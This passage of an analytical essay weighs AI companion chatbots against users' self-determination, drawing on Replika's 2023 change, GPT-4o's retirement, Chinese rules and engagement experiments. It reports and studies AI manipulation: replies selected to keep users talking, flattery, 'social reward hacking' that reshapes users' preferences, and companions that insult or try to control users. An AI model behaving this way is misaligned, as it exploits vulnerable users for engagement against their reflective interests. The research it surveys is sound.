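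Lange's remedies are meant to hold operators accountable from outside the conversation, since nothing within it does. An operator shouldn't let a chatbot say "I'll always be here for you" unless the operator will honor that promise. It should announce updates that alter a chatbot's personality and let users opt out of them for a time. Lange also suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships, limits on making money from intimate disclosures, and help for users when a service closes. Operators of general-purpose assistants have weaker versions of these duties if they can foresee that people will use the assistant as a companion and allow it.

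The argument is strong on promises and notice, but less convincing when it claims that a wrong remains after an operator has kept every promise. If an operator tells users that a companion will run unchanged for two years, and it does, they have received what they were led to expect. An operator also can't simply give up the power to change a chatbot, because someone must be able to correct one that approves of harmful ideas. OpenAI used this power both to release the flattering GPT-4o update and to withdraw it. That supports conditions on how operators use the power, rather than a veto for every user.

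### Replika's change in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's developer, Luka, strengthened its age checks. It also removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for adults worldwide, and the chatbots began answering advances with "let's change the subject". Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion.

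*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts on Reddit's Replika forums from before and after that date, in January and February 2023.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

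The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably caused the reaction. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, and in 40 of them users linked their sadness to losing the companion altogether. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

These figures describe what people posted, so they are a poor guide to how many users suffered. Users who never used the feature had less reason to post, and writing "I feel alone" does not establish a mental health problem. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of the research, reports that in a survey taken shortly after the change, users who felt their companion had become a different one mourned more and had worse mental health.

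On 24 March, Luka offered the old version of Replika to everyone who had signed up before February. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) quotes Luka's chief executive admitting to users that their Replika had changed: "its personality was gone, and gone was your unique relationship". The Italian order concerned Italians' data and the protection of minors, but Luka also changed Replika for adults in other countries. Its reversal suggests that it had other options.

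### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On 7 August 2025 it replaced the model with GPT-5, after having GPT-4o write its own eulogy at the launch event. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI soon brought the model back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. On 29 January 2026 the company gave fifteen days' notice of a second withdrawal, which it carried out.

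In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote about a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Others objected mainly to losing the choice: "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% also made demands about rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no mention of lost choice. That gap is uncertain because the first group is so small.

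Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of the sorting against a human reader. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted GPT-4o to stay or return. Only about 1% asked for compensation or other redress. This is what one would expect if, as Lange argues, the wrong lies in power that isn't accountable to the user.

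OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. It did not say whether the 0.1% was a share of all users or only of those who could still select the model. If it was a share of all users, the total included free-tier users, who could not select GPT-4o, and the 0.1% still amounted to hundreds of thousands of people.

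Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. GPT-4o remained available through OpenAI's developer interface, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the version it had kept in line with the one in ChatGPT, leaving older ones.

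It isn't fair to expect OpenAI to keep every old model running forever, especially one it knew flattered people. Users have a stronger claim to a decent ending, with notice, an explanation and a way to keep what they can.

### Chinese users who lost companions

Five Chinese state agencies issued rules for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its feature for creating custom characters on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen had closed theirs by 15 July. Dedicated companion apps such as Maoxiang and Xingye stayed open with new restrictions.

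Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social network. They searched for posts published between 10 April and 10 August and found 4,035 with images. They then used a language model that had matched human readers on 94.5% of a test sample, and it classified 1,556 of the posts as relevant. From these, they drew 120 at random, with quotas for period, length and number of comments. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 posts had disappeared, which left 89 posts, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, to code. They paraphrased what they cite to protect people's privacy.

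Users objected to descriptions of their attachment as mainly unhealthy dependence. They wrote that they had turned to AI because of loneliness, distress, family conflict or a lack of other support. One argued that taking the AI away leaves such people with even less, and another that protection shouldn't mean removing access and choice. Some complained that the restrictions treated adults like minors and dismissed relationships of several years as casual use.

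These users were not against all limits. One would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if established relationships could continue. Others proposed:

- stronger protection for minors, with adults free to choose a companion's role
- time reminders, and restrictions on particular functions in place of full removal
- explanations of decisions about accounts, and a way to appeal
- longer notice, complete exports, read-only access to old conversations, and help with moving

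People were often disappointed when they moved a companion to another app. Even with the old records, the new chatbot might fail to recall a shared event or speak in the familiar way. One user felt this was like losing a lover a second time.

Users also disagreed about whom to blame. Some reasoned that closing Doubao's characters must have been a choice, since Maoxiang, from the same company, stayed open. Others answered that the two apps had different purposes and safeguards. When Doubao users called for bad reviews of Maoxiang, Maoxiang users objected that the campaign would endanger their companions too.

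The study can't show how common any of these views were. Some commenters may never have had a companion, and people who were relieved to be free of one had little reason to comment. The study also can't show that the rules forced any operator to close anything.

### The case for protective limits

Someone who favors limits can accept that users know their own feelings and still worry about what produced them. If an operator has encouraged a user's wish to continue, as Chai did by selecting replies likely to keep people writing, that wish is weak evidence of what the user would want after thinking it over.

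Users can't fix this by choosing more carefully. Nobody can inspect a reward model from inside a conversation, and an operator that gives up a profitable tactic may fall behind a competitor that keeps using it. A rule that binds every operator can give people a product that many would prefer but none could get by shopping around.

Protests like those over GPT-4o make a flawed product harder to correct. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. But if a regulator treats every protest as a symptom of dependence, nothing users say can count against the policy.

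### The case against paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an adult's own good is never a sufficient reason for coercion, partly because people know their own circumstances better than any official does. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot knows which friends he has tried to ring and what his evenings were like before, which a regulator may not see.

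Taking a chatbot away from a lonely user doesn't give him a friend. Muldoon and Parke, among the industry's harshest critics, cite research suggesting that companions can offer cheap, accessible support and relieve loneliness. A ban would most hurt the people with the fewest alternatives, since people with full lives would hardly notice the loss. Anyone considering a ban should also take into account the distress that followed Replika's change.

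The objection would hold even if the regulator were right about the man's welfare, because someone who may make only the choices that experts approve of is not running their own life. Adults may stay in unhappy marriages or give their savings to a church, and few people want the state to end a friendship because one friend depends too much on the other. Other people have shaped all these attachments, often with interests of their own, so outside influence can't by itself take away a person's right to decide.

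This is a strong argument against a state that forbids a willing operator to serve a willing adult. It doesn't give the adult a right to continued service from an operator that wants to stop. It also doesn't justify an operator's retention tactics, since a user's freedom to have a companion doesn't entitle the operator to manipulate her.

### When a limit replaces the user's decision

Limits on what operators may do to users are easier to justify than limits on what users may choose. Users who want to stay lose nothing if a chatbot is forbidden to beg them to, whereas a ban on romantic companions for adults overrides people who have thought about it and want one.

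Time limits can support a user's own decision or replace it. If a man who says good night to his chatbot at 23:30 sets the app to lock at 23:00, he has chosen the limit himself. A law that requires the operator to offer such a lock, or to remind him after two hours, helps him carry out his own decision. A law that closes the app at 23:00 for every adult makes the decision for him, though he may get the same amount of sleep in each case.

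Regulators could also ask current and former users which limits they would accept, preferably at a calm moment. The Chinese users' proposals are a start, although they come mostly from people who wanted to keep their companions.

How operators comply with a rule matters as much as its wording. China's rules prohibit operators from inducing emotional dependence but leave users free to continue an attachment. An operator that can't tell when it has crossed that line may find it cheapest to close the feature, which takes the choice away from its users. Luka's response to the Italian order had much the same effect. A state that wants to protect users' decisions therefore has to require notice, data exports and appeals along with the limit on operators.

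On this view, adults decide whether an attachment is worth having, and the state decides which methods operators may use to encourage it. An operator may stop offering a companion, but it owes users what it led them to expect.

### Minors and people in crisis

Mill excluded children from his principle. A further reason to exclude them here is that asking what someone would endorse on reflection assumes fairly settled values. A fourteen-year-old is still forming hers, and a companion she talks to every night may help shape them. That justifies limits she can't switch off. Xingye's mode for minors, for example, reportedly restricts use between 22:00 and 06:00 and asks for a guardian's details.

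A minor may be just as attached as an adult, so her age doesn't justify ending the relationship overnight without warning or human help. Rules for minors also affect adults, because operators have to guess users' ages. OpenAI has introduced age prediction in most markets as part of what it calls "treating adults like adults". An adult whom the system takes for seventeen is treated as a minor and needs a quick way to correct the mistake.

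Mill argues that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the walker doesn't want to fall into the river. Interrupting a person in a suicidal crisis can likewise preserve their ability to decide later, when they may want something else. This reason supports a brief intervention, but only while the crisis lasts.

OpenAI went further, confirming in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation on "sensitive and emotional topics", whichever model the user had chosen. That description covers grief for a parent as well as a plan for suicide. In Wu's data, 21% of the posts that made a demand opposed interventions of this general kind, including safety mechanisms and restrictions on the model's behaviour. These complaints can't show whether switching helped anyone in danger. But a sudden change in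 the chatbot's manner may hurt people in crisis most. An operator could add urgent help while keeping the familiar manner, tell the user what it is doing, and return to the chosen model afterwards.

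## Does heavy use show that users are well served?

An operator can argue that if adults may decide for themselves whether a chatbot is worth their time, the millions who use one have decided that it is. OpenAI, for example, treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. How much return visits prove depends on why people come back, which several recent experiments have tried to determine.

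### The revealed-preference argument

A woman who could watch a film or ring a friend but talks to a chatbot instead presumably expects to gain more from the chatbot. She might be wrong once, but after six months she knows what it does for her. If she also pays $10 a month for it, it is presumably worth at least that much to her.

The argument that heavy use shows users are well served is stronger than its critics usually allow. The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want, but they tend to give respectable answers and can underrate what a chatbot will do for them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) found that people felt less lonely after fifteen minutes with a chatbot than they had predicted, so critics can't assume that people only err towards too much use. In app reviews, Replika users who mentioned loneliness gave it an average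 of 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 from other reviewers, although lonely people may give higher ratings in general.

But the inference fails if the user had no decent alternative, or if what keeps her talking isn't what does her good.

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less. People can also want and like a late-night conversation without approving of it on reflection. An operator's usage logs mostly measure wanting, rather than liking or approval.

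### A model of a user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper turns this comparison into a model of someone scrolling through a feed. The model also fits a chat if each exchange of messages replaces a post.

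The user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the model treats the thoughtful side's judgement as his real interest. After each exchange, there is a probability q that he still has something to gain from the conversation. There is also a probability p that the exchange appeals to his impulsive side, which then carries on whether or not he has anything left to gain. Useful exchanges are worth v on average, and the time each one takes would be worth W if he spent it on something else, such as sleep. Then:

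average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the conversation that is useful to him, and the second covers what follows, when he stays only because each reply draws him to the next. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Chatbot | q | p | Exchanges | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
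| Useful for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Some pull | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong pull | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Strongest pull he will put up with | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

An operator can double the length of the man's conversation by making the chatbot useful for longer, which doubles his benefit, or by making it harder to stop using, which eliminates his benefit. The operator's log shows twenty exchanges in both cases. If the operator makes the chatbot even harder to stop using, the man no longer opens the app at all, so engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero.

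Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform operator that sincerely wants to make its users happy and fails only because it treats what they do as what they prefer. An operator that also earns money from long conversations has less reason to look for this mistake.

The replies that are hardest to resist may also be the most enjoyable, so pull isn't always bad for the user. Suppose v rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The man is then best off with conversations of about 12 exchanges, which give him a net benefit of nearly 15. But engagement peaks at about 30 exchanges, where his net benefit is again zero.

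The model also favors operators by assuming that users know their own weakness and stay away if visits aren't worth it on average. Under that assumption, anyone who keeps coming back does at least as well as W on average. But real users may judge less well, and W may be very low for someone with nowhere else to turn.

### What fifteen minutes can do

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. In one, people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending fifteen minutes in one of five ways.

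| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to a stranger online | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ). The change for YouTube was too small to be statistically reliable. The researchers had excluded half of their 601 recruits, mostly because of one confusing question, but the results held when they included them.

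In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a companion chatbot for fifteen minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 in an average session. The drop was largest on the first day and similar in size on the following days, which suggests that most of the relief had worn off by the next day. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but it did so too among 362 people who only filled in the daily questionnaire, so the gradual decline can't be attributed to the chatbot.

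A chatbot's warmth helps it reduce loneliness. When 1,381 people each tried one of three chatbots, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion, by 2.1 with an emotionless assistant, and not at all with a bot limited to tasks such as grammar and arithmetic. Operators can fairly tell critics who distrust this friendliness that it also helps users feel less lonely.

### Heavy use and loneliness

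*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run for MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale of 1 to 4, and 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers did not assign how much time people spent, so these results do not show that the chatbot made people lonelier. The analysis controlled for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who had a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more because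 of it. In the other study, one-week participants who sent more messages got slightly more relief from each session, but this is also a correlation.

The randomised comparisons are more trustworthy, but they don't clearly support either side. People given the engaging voice used the chatbot longest, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. For the same amount of use, they were a little less lonely and less dependent than the text users, but this advantage faded among the heaviest users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but also less dependent. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one helped or hurt.

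A Stanford-led experiment comes closer to answering that. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, reports that researchers recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks. The others gave them up for one day. Loneliness fell about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to AI. The two-week group also spent more time with others in person.

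These were regular users, so by the revealed-preference argument they should have lost something by stopping. They may have, because a person can become slightly less lonely but much slower at work. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the result is weak evidence about people who confide in a companion every night. The effect was also only a third of the size the study was designed to detect, and all the participants had been willing to stop for $40 a week.

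### When wanting and liking come apart

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly tested the distinction between wanting and liking in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted an open model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to intensely "relationship-seeking", meaning that the model joked, talked about its own feelings and showed an interest in the user's life. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for four weeks. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday about either emotional topics or politics.

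At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose. Participants' sadness when conversations ended increased each week, and it increased faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, and some sadness at an ending is ordinary. But participants also felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, which would be unexpected if a friendship were deepening.

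Warm versions also increased people's desire to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. They had no measurable effect on mental health. The difference between warm and cold versions was zero for emotional health and 0.04 standard deviations for social health, too small to distinguish from chance. People felt better right after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

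The researchers then sorted participants by how their ratings had changed.

- 45.2% came to like the chatbot more and want it more.
- 18.1% came to like it less and want it less.
- 13.8% came to like it more without wanting it more.
- 23.0% came to want it more while liking it less.

The researchers call the last pattern a sign of dependency forming. It describes the direction of a person's ratings and is not a diagnosis, and it appeared with every kind of chatbot. In the largest group, wanting and liking grew together, which fits the operators' account. But the chatbot's design changed the share of people who showed each pattern. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the dependency pattern. When they compared warm, emotional conversations with cold, political ones, the estimate was one more for every 11 people.

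Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, because the warmest versions put people off. A typical model released in 2025 was slightly below that level, so an operator that tested small increases in warmth would probably see engagement rise. A short test would not show that the appeal fades over time.

### Dependence and the most vulnerable users

Averages can hide a small group who fare badly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who had used companion apps before were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end, and people with a strong tendency to become attached to others were lonelier. The researchers didn't assign these characteristics,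 so the findings suggest which users to watch but don't establish the cause.

Surveys of people in difficulty are more alarming and harder to interpret. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes one by Chandra and colleagues, in which 283 people with mental health problems reported overreliance, social withdrawal and loss of agency, among other things. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have withdrawn anyway.

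Whether any of this amounts to addiction is disputed. Neuroscience News reports that researchers analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were, and consider their analysis a strong case for AI addiction. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) also proposes treating intensive use within a behavioural addiction framework.

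In a more sceptical review, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against psychological definitions of attachment and problematic use, and found that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction. As Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, a person who is attached to someone in the psychological sense wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. Problematic use means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing despite real harm.

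The review found only weak evidence of addiction, which doesn't show that nobody is addicted. Its selection was not exhaustive, and the reviewers had lost the logs of their original search. Still, it is a useful corrective to questionnaires that label ordinary reliance as illness. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* likewise cautions against reading a high dependence score as proof of harm. For self-determination, whether the person endorses the habit matters more than the diagnosis.

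### People who stay because other care is missing

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that many users know the risks and keep using chatbots for emotional support because they have no better option. Over six months, they followed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose chatbots for their emotional well-being at least once a week. They excluded anyone in acute distress. All 18 gave a first interview, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a closing interview.

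Most users had started with work or study and drifted into personal matters. One noticed the shift only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Several had lost therapy or couldn't afford it, and one couldn't pay $200 even after an online service offered a discount. Others had moved for work or emigrated, which cut them off from both therapists and friends. Some had people around them but felt judged by them or didn't want to wear them out with complaints.

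Participants valued a listener who was free at any hour, cost little, didn't judge and helped them put feelings into words, but they also saw drawbacks. One complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word", and another that it would validate anything. Many wrote instructions telling it not to flatter them, but had to keep enforcing them, often when they were least able to. One said it encouraged her to dissect situations that she could have moved on from much faster. Another found that its questions made her "spiral worse", until a session with a human therapist resolved the issue.

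Sessions recorded in the diary entries lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. A man who had built a romantic partner in ChatGPT knew that it was a program, but his heart rate rose when he talked to it. After cutting down, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" and called it an addiction. Some participants set limits or left. One was drifting away from companion apps after reading about manipulative farewells.

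Vecchione and colleagues call continued use under these conditions "constrained agency". They argue that warnings won't help much because participants already had the information but lacked other options. One participant told them, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't."

This is a serious objection to the revealed-preference argument. If a village has only one shop, its customers' loyalty shows that they prefer it to a long drive, but not that its prices are fair. In the model of the two-sided user, scarce care lowers W. If W is halved, the chatbot is exactly as hard to put down as before, but the twenty-exchange conversation that gave the man no net benefit now gives him 10, because he has less without it.

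The study supports the claim about scarcity better than the claim about design. Participants believed that companies built chatbots to hold their attention, but they couldn't see inside the companies, and the researchers say they began the study believing that current governance is inadequate. The study had only eighteen volunteers, probably more reflective than most, so it can't show how common such constraints are. Vecchione and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that associates AI companionship with smaller social networks. This could mean that chatbots displace friends or, more simply, that people with few friends seek out chatbots.

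### Compared with what?

Scarcity can also count in the operators' favour, because even a flawed chatbot may help someone who would otherwise lie awake. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that a chatbot has no single effect on people, because its effect depends on what they would have done otherwise. In the fifteen-minute experiment, the chatbot did better than doing nothing but only as well as a stranger, and the experiment didn't include an evening with friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned peer relieved loneliness more than texting with an AI companion, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

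A trial's comparison group can make a chatbot look more effective than it is. Tappin describes a trial in which Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for therapy, improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks. The control group was on a waiting list, and waiting for treatment may make people worse. For some patients, though, a waiting list is the alternative to a chatbot. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* and found that the evidence was strongest for therapeutic chatbots relieving symptoms in the short term. They describe the evidence that companions reduce loneliness over longer periods as still emerging.

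People's alternatives to chatbots also change as chatbots spread. Tappin notes that the friend you would once have phoned may now be busy with a chatbot too. If so, a chatbot could be better than each person's alternatives even as those alternatives get worse.

The argument from alternatives works well against a ban, but it is a weaker defence of an operator's design choices. An operator chooses between versions of a chatbot, so its choice should be compared with another version it could have offered. The man who is alone at 23:30 may be better off with a chatbot that pressures him to keep talking than with none, and better off still with one that lets him go to bed. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of a chatbot, as did Ibrahim and colleagues in their three-week study of sycophancy, so their results are relevant to design even if every version is better than none.

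### Feeling better and deciding for oneself

Suppose the man keeps up his late conversations for a month and feels less lonely, but stops going to the Thursday football he used to enjoy because he is tired and the chatbot is easier. If he thinks it over and prefers his new evenings, he has changed his life and nobody has grounds for complaint. If he wishes he still went to football, he feels better but has less say in how he lives, and a loneliness questionnaire will record only the improvement.

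Users can also feel worse while gaining more control over their lives. A chatbot's question about how his sister saw their quarrel may spoil a user's evening but leave him better able to decide whether to call her. The participant who cut down on his ChatGPT partner went through something like withdrawal. If, on reflection, he wanted to cut down, he had more control over his life even though he felt worse.

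Well-being still matters to self-determination. A man too lonely to sleep will struggle to weigh his options, and fifteen minutes of relief may let him think clearly.

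## How would a chatbot be designed to support self-determination?

Chai's app drafts four replies and shows the one most likely to keep the user writing. The same method could pick the reply that best helps users run their own lives, but someone would first have to decide what such a reply looks like. Researchers have proposed several answers but tested very few of them on real users.

### Alignment with a user who changes

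In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people want, and researchers usually take those wants as given. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption fails once a user feels he is in a relationship with a chatbot, because the relationship changes both what he wants and how he judges what he gets. Kirk also led the four-week experiment in which some people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less.

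The paper's name for the danger is "social reward hacking". Reward hacking happens when a system earns its score in a way its makers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. In the social version, a chatbot raises its score by using flattery or displays of need to shape the user's preferences. The user talks longer, discloses more or gives better ratings, but their long-term well-being suffers.

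Under socioaffective alignment, developers would also have to get the system's influence on the user right. Kirk and colleagues connect this to the three needs in Deci and Ryan's theory, each of which raises a question. For competence, the question is whether to serve what the user wants now or what will help him later. For autonomy, it is how his choices can remain his own when the chatbot helps to form them. For relatedness, it is how to weigh the chatbot's company against other people's.

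A chatbot designed to support self-determination would say good night at 23:30, and its developers wouldn't count another message from the man as a success. If he said good night later every week, the chatbot might point this out one afternoon and ask whether he minded. The paper calls for systems that help users "recognize relational dynamics they would not reflectively endorse", which is close to Frankfurt's test.

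However, it offers no formula or experiment. Kirk and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. For example, a man who takes up running because a chatbot encouraged him has been influenced, but he may be happy about it. If developers can't distinguish his case from undue influence, they can't train a model to do so.

### Autonomy, competence and other people

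In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) list six ways an assistant can support a person's agency: ask clarifying questions, avoid trying to change the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning and maintain social boundaries. To test whether an assistant respects users' values, they invent users with odd priorities, such as someone who would give up money for palindromes. A good assistant helps this user act on that priority without trying to change it.

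An assistant that followed this list would let the man go to bed, since he has decided to. If he brought up his colleague the next day, it would ask what he thought of the situation before giving its own view.

The last item on the list is open to dispute. An assistant loses points for agreeing to be someone's girlfriend, on the grounds that such relationships encourage over-reliance. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would consider this agreement appropriate in a product built for companionship. If a user would endorse the relationship on reflection, the chatbot's agreement does not seem to make her less self-determined.

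Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius, in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* (2026), apply power-dependence theory, which holds that people depend more on a source of something they need when they have fewer alternatives. Designers could therefore reduce dependence without making the chatbot colder, by having it help users find other company. It might help a user practise making friends, suggest a local sports league, or refer her to a therapist in a crisis. On this account, dependence becomes harmful when a user finds it hard to stop using the chatbot despite being hurt by it.

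They also draw on resource substitution theory, according to which people gain most from a resource when they have few substitutes for it. Together, the two theories imply that the people a chatbot helps most are also the people it makes most dependent.

Under this design, the chatbot would ask the man on Wednesday whether he was going to football the next day. The design would add nothing at 23:30. Campos-Castillo and colleagues present no test of this suggestion, and it can backfire. Some people confide in a chatbot because their family would judge them, and a referral right after a confession may sound like a dismissal.

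The same paper suggests a gentler way to remind users that they are talking to software. A chatbot playing a girlfriend would become a friend, then a personal assistant, and finally describe itself as an AI, because an abrupt switch may distress the user. But Replika's users grieved when their companions changed roles, and a gradual change that they hadn't asked for could hurt as much as a sudden one.

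### Showing the chatbot's aims

Because participants had mixed reactions to the hidden goals of the chatbot Day, Yun and colleagues proposed a "translucent" design. Users could choose to see the chatbot's current strategy and the memories it was drawing on for a reply, and correct either immediately. They could also switch the chatbot from a "coaching mode", in which it leads, to a "listening mode", in which the user leads.

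If the chatbot asked the man about his colleague at bedtime, he could open this view and read that it was returning to an unfinished topic. He could then tell the chatbot not to do this after eleven.

Yun and colleagues haven't built the design, and their participants reacted to a single reveal in an interview rather than having the information available every evening. A more basic difficulty is that a chatbot can only display aims that someone has written down. Day's aims were in its instructions, but Chai's aim of keeping people writing was in its reward model. An honest display for Chai would have to read "We chose this reply because people tend to answer it", and only the operator could supply that sentence. Users also may not think to look for it. Day's users sometimes attributed a change in its behaviour to a bad day, and users of a commercial app could make the same mistake when the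 operator introduces a new model or runs an A/B test.

### Help that users call for

For *How Do Users Negotiate Harmful Value Conflicts with AI Companions?*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2024) built Minion, a browser extension that adds a help button to Character.AI and Talkie. Users can press it when a companion insults them or tries to control them, then choose from four replies that GPT-4o writes for that situation. One reply might propose a compromise, and another might step out of the role-play to say that the remark was hurtful.

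The researchers built 40 scenarios from complaints that users had posted online, and 22 people spent a week arguing with the companions in them. Of the 274 arguments, 16 remained unresolved. Xiao and colleagues say this doesn't measure whether Minion works. All the participants had the button, and their instructions were to win respect and an apology.

The study offers better evidence of the effort these arguments required. They averaged about 12 exchanges, and participants found it wearing to keep restating the same boundary. In 10 of the 16 unresolved cases, the companion kept expressing bigoted views or a desire for control, and in two, the platform's filter cut the companion off mid-dispute.

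Participants liked deciding for themselves when something had gone wrong. But one heavy user began to borrow Minion's phrases and joked that "it feels like two AIs are having a conversation". Such borrowing is a drawback in a tool meant to help people stand up for their own values.

Such a button might offer the man at 23:30 the reply "I'd like to talk about that, but not tonight." He may well wonder why he needs it. Xiao and colleagues raise this objection to their own tool, arguing that it can make users responsible for safety work that belongs to the platform. They would keep it for ordinary disagreements that a user finds worth having, and make operators deal with discrimination and coercion. By the same reasoning, an operator that can stop the bedtime question should do so rather than give the man a tool for declining it.

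### Friction and endings

Kirk and colleagues suggest "friction by design", small obstacles that nudge people away from AI help so that their own abilities don't weaken. A chatbot might ask the man how he thinks his sister saw their quarrel before giving its opinion. At bedtime, it might say good night and save everything else for the morning. Kirk and colleagues report no trial of this, though Flourish's plain farewells show that a companion can at least let people end a conversation.

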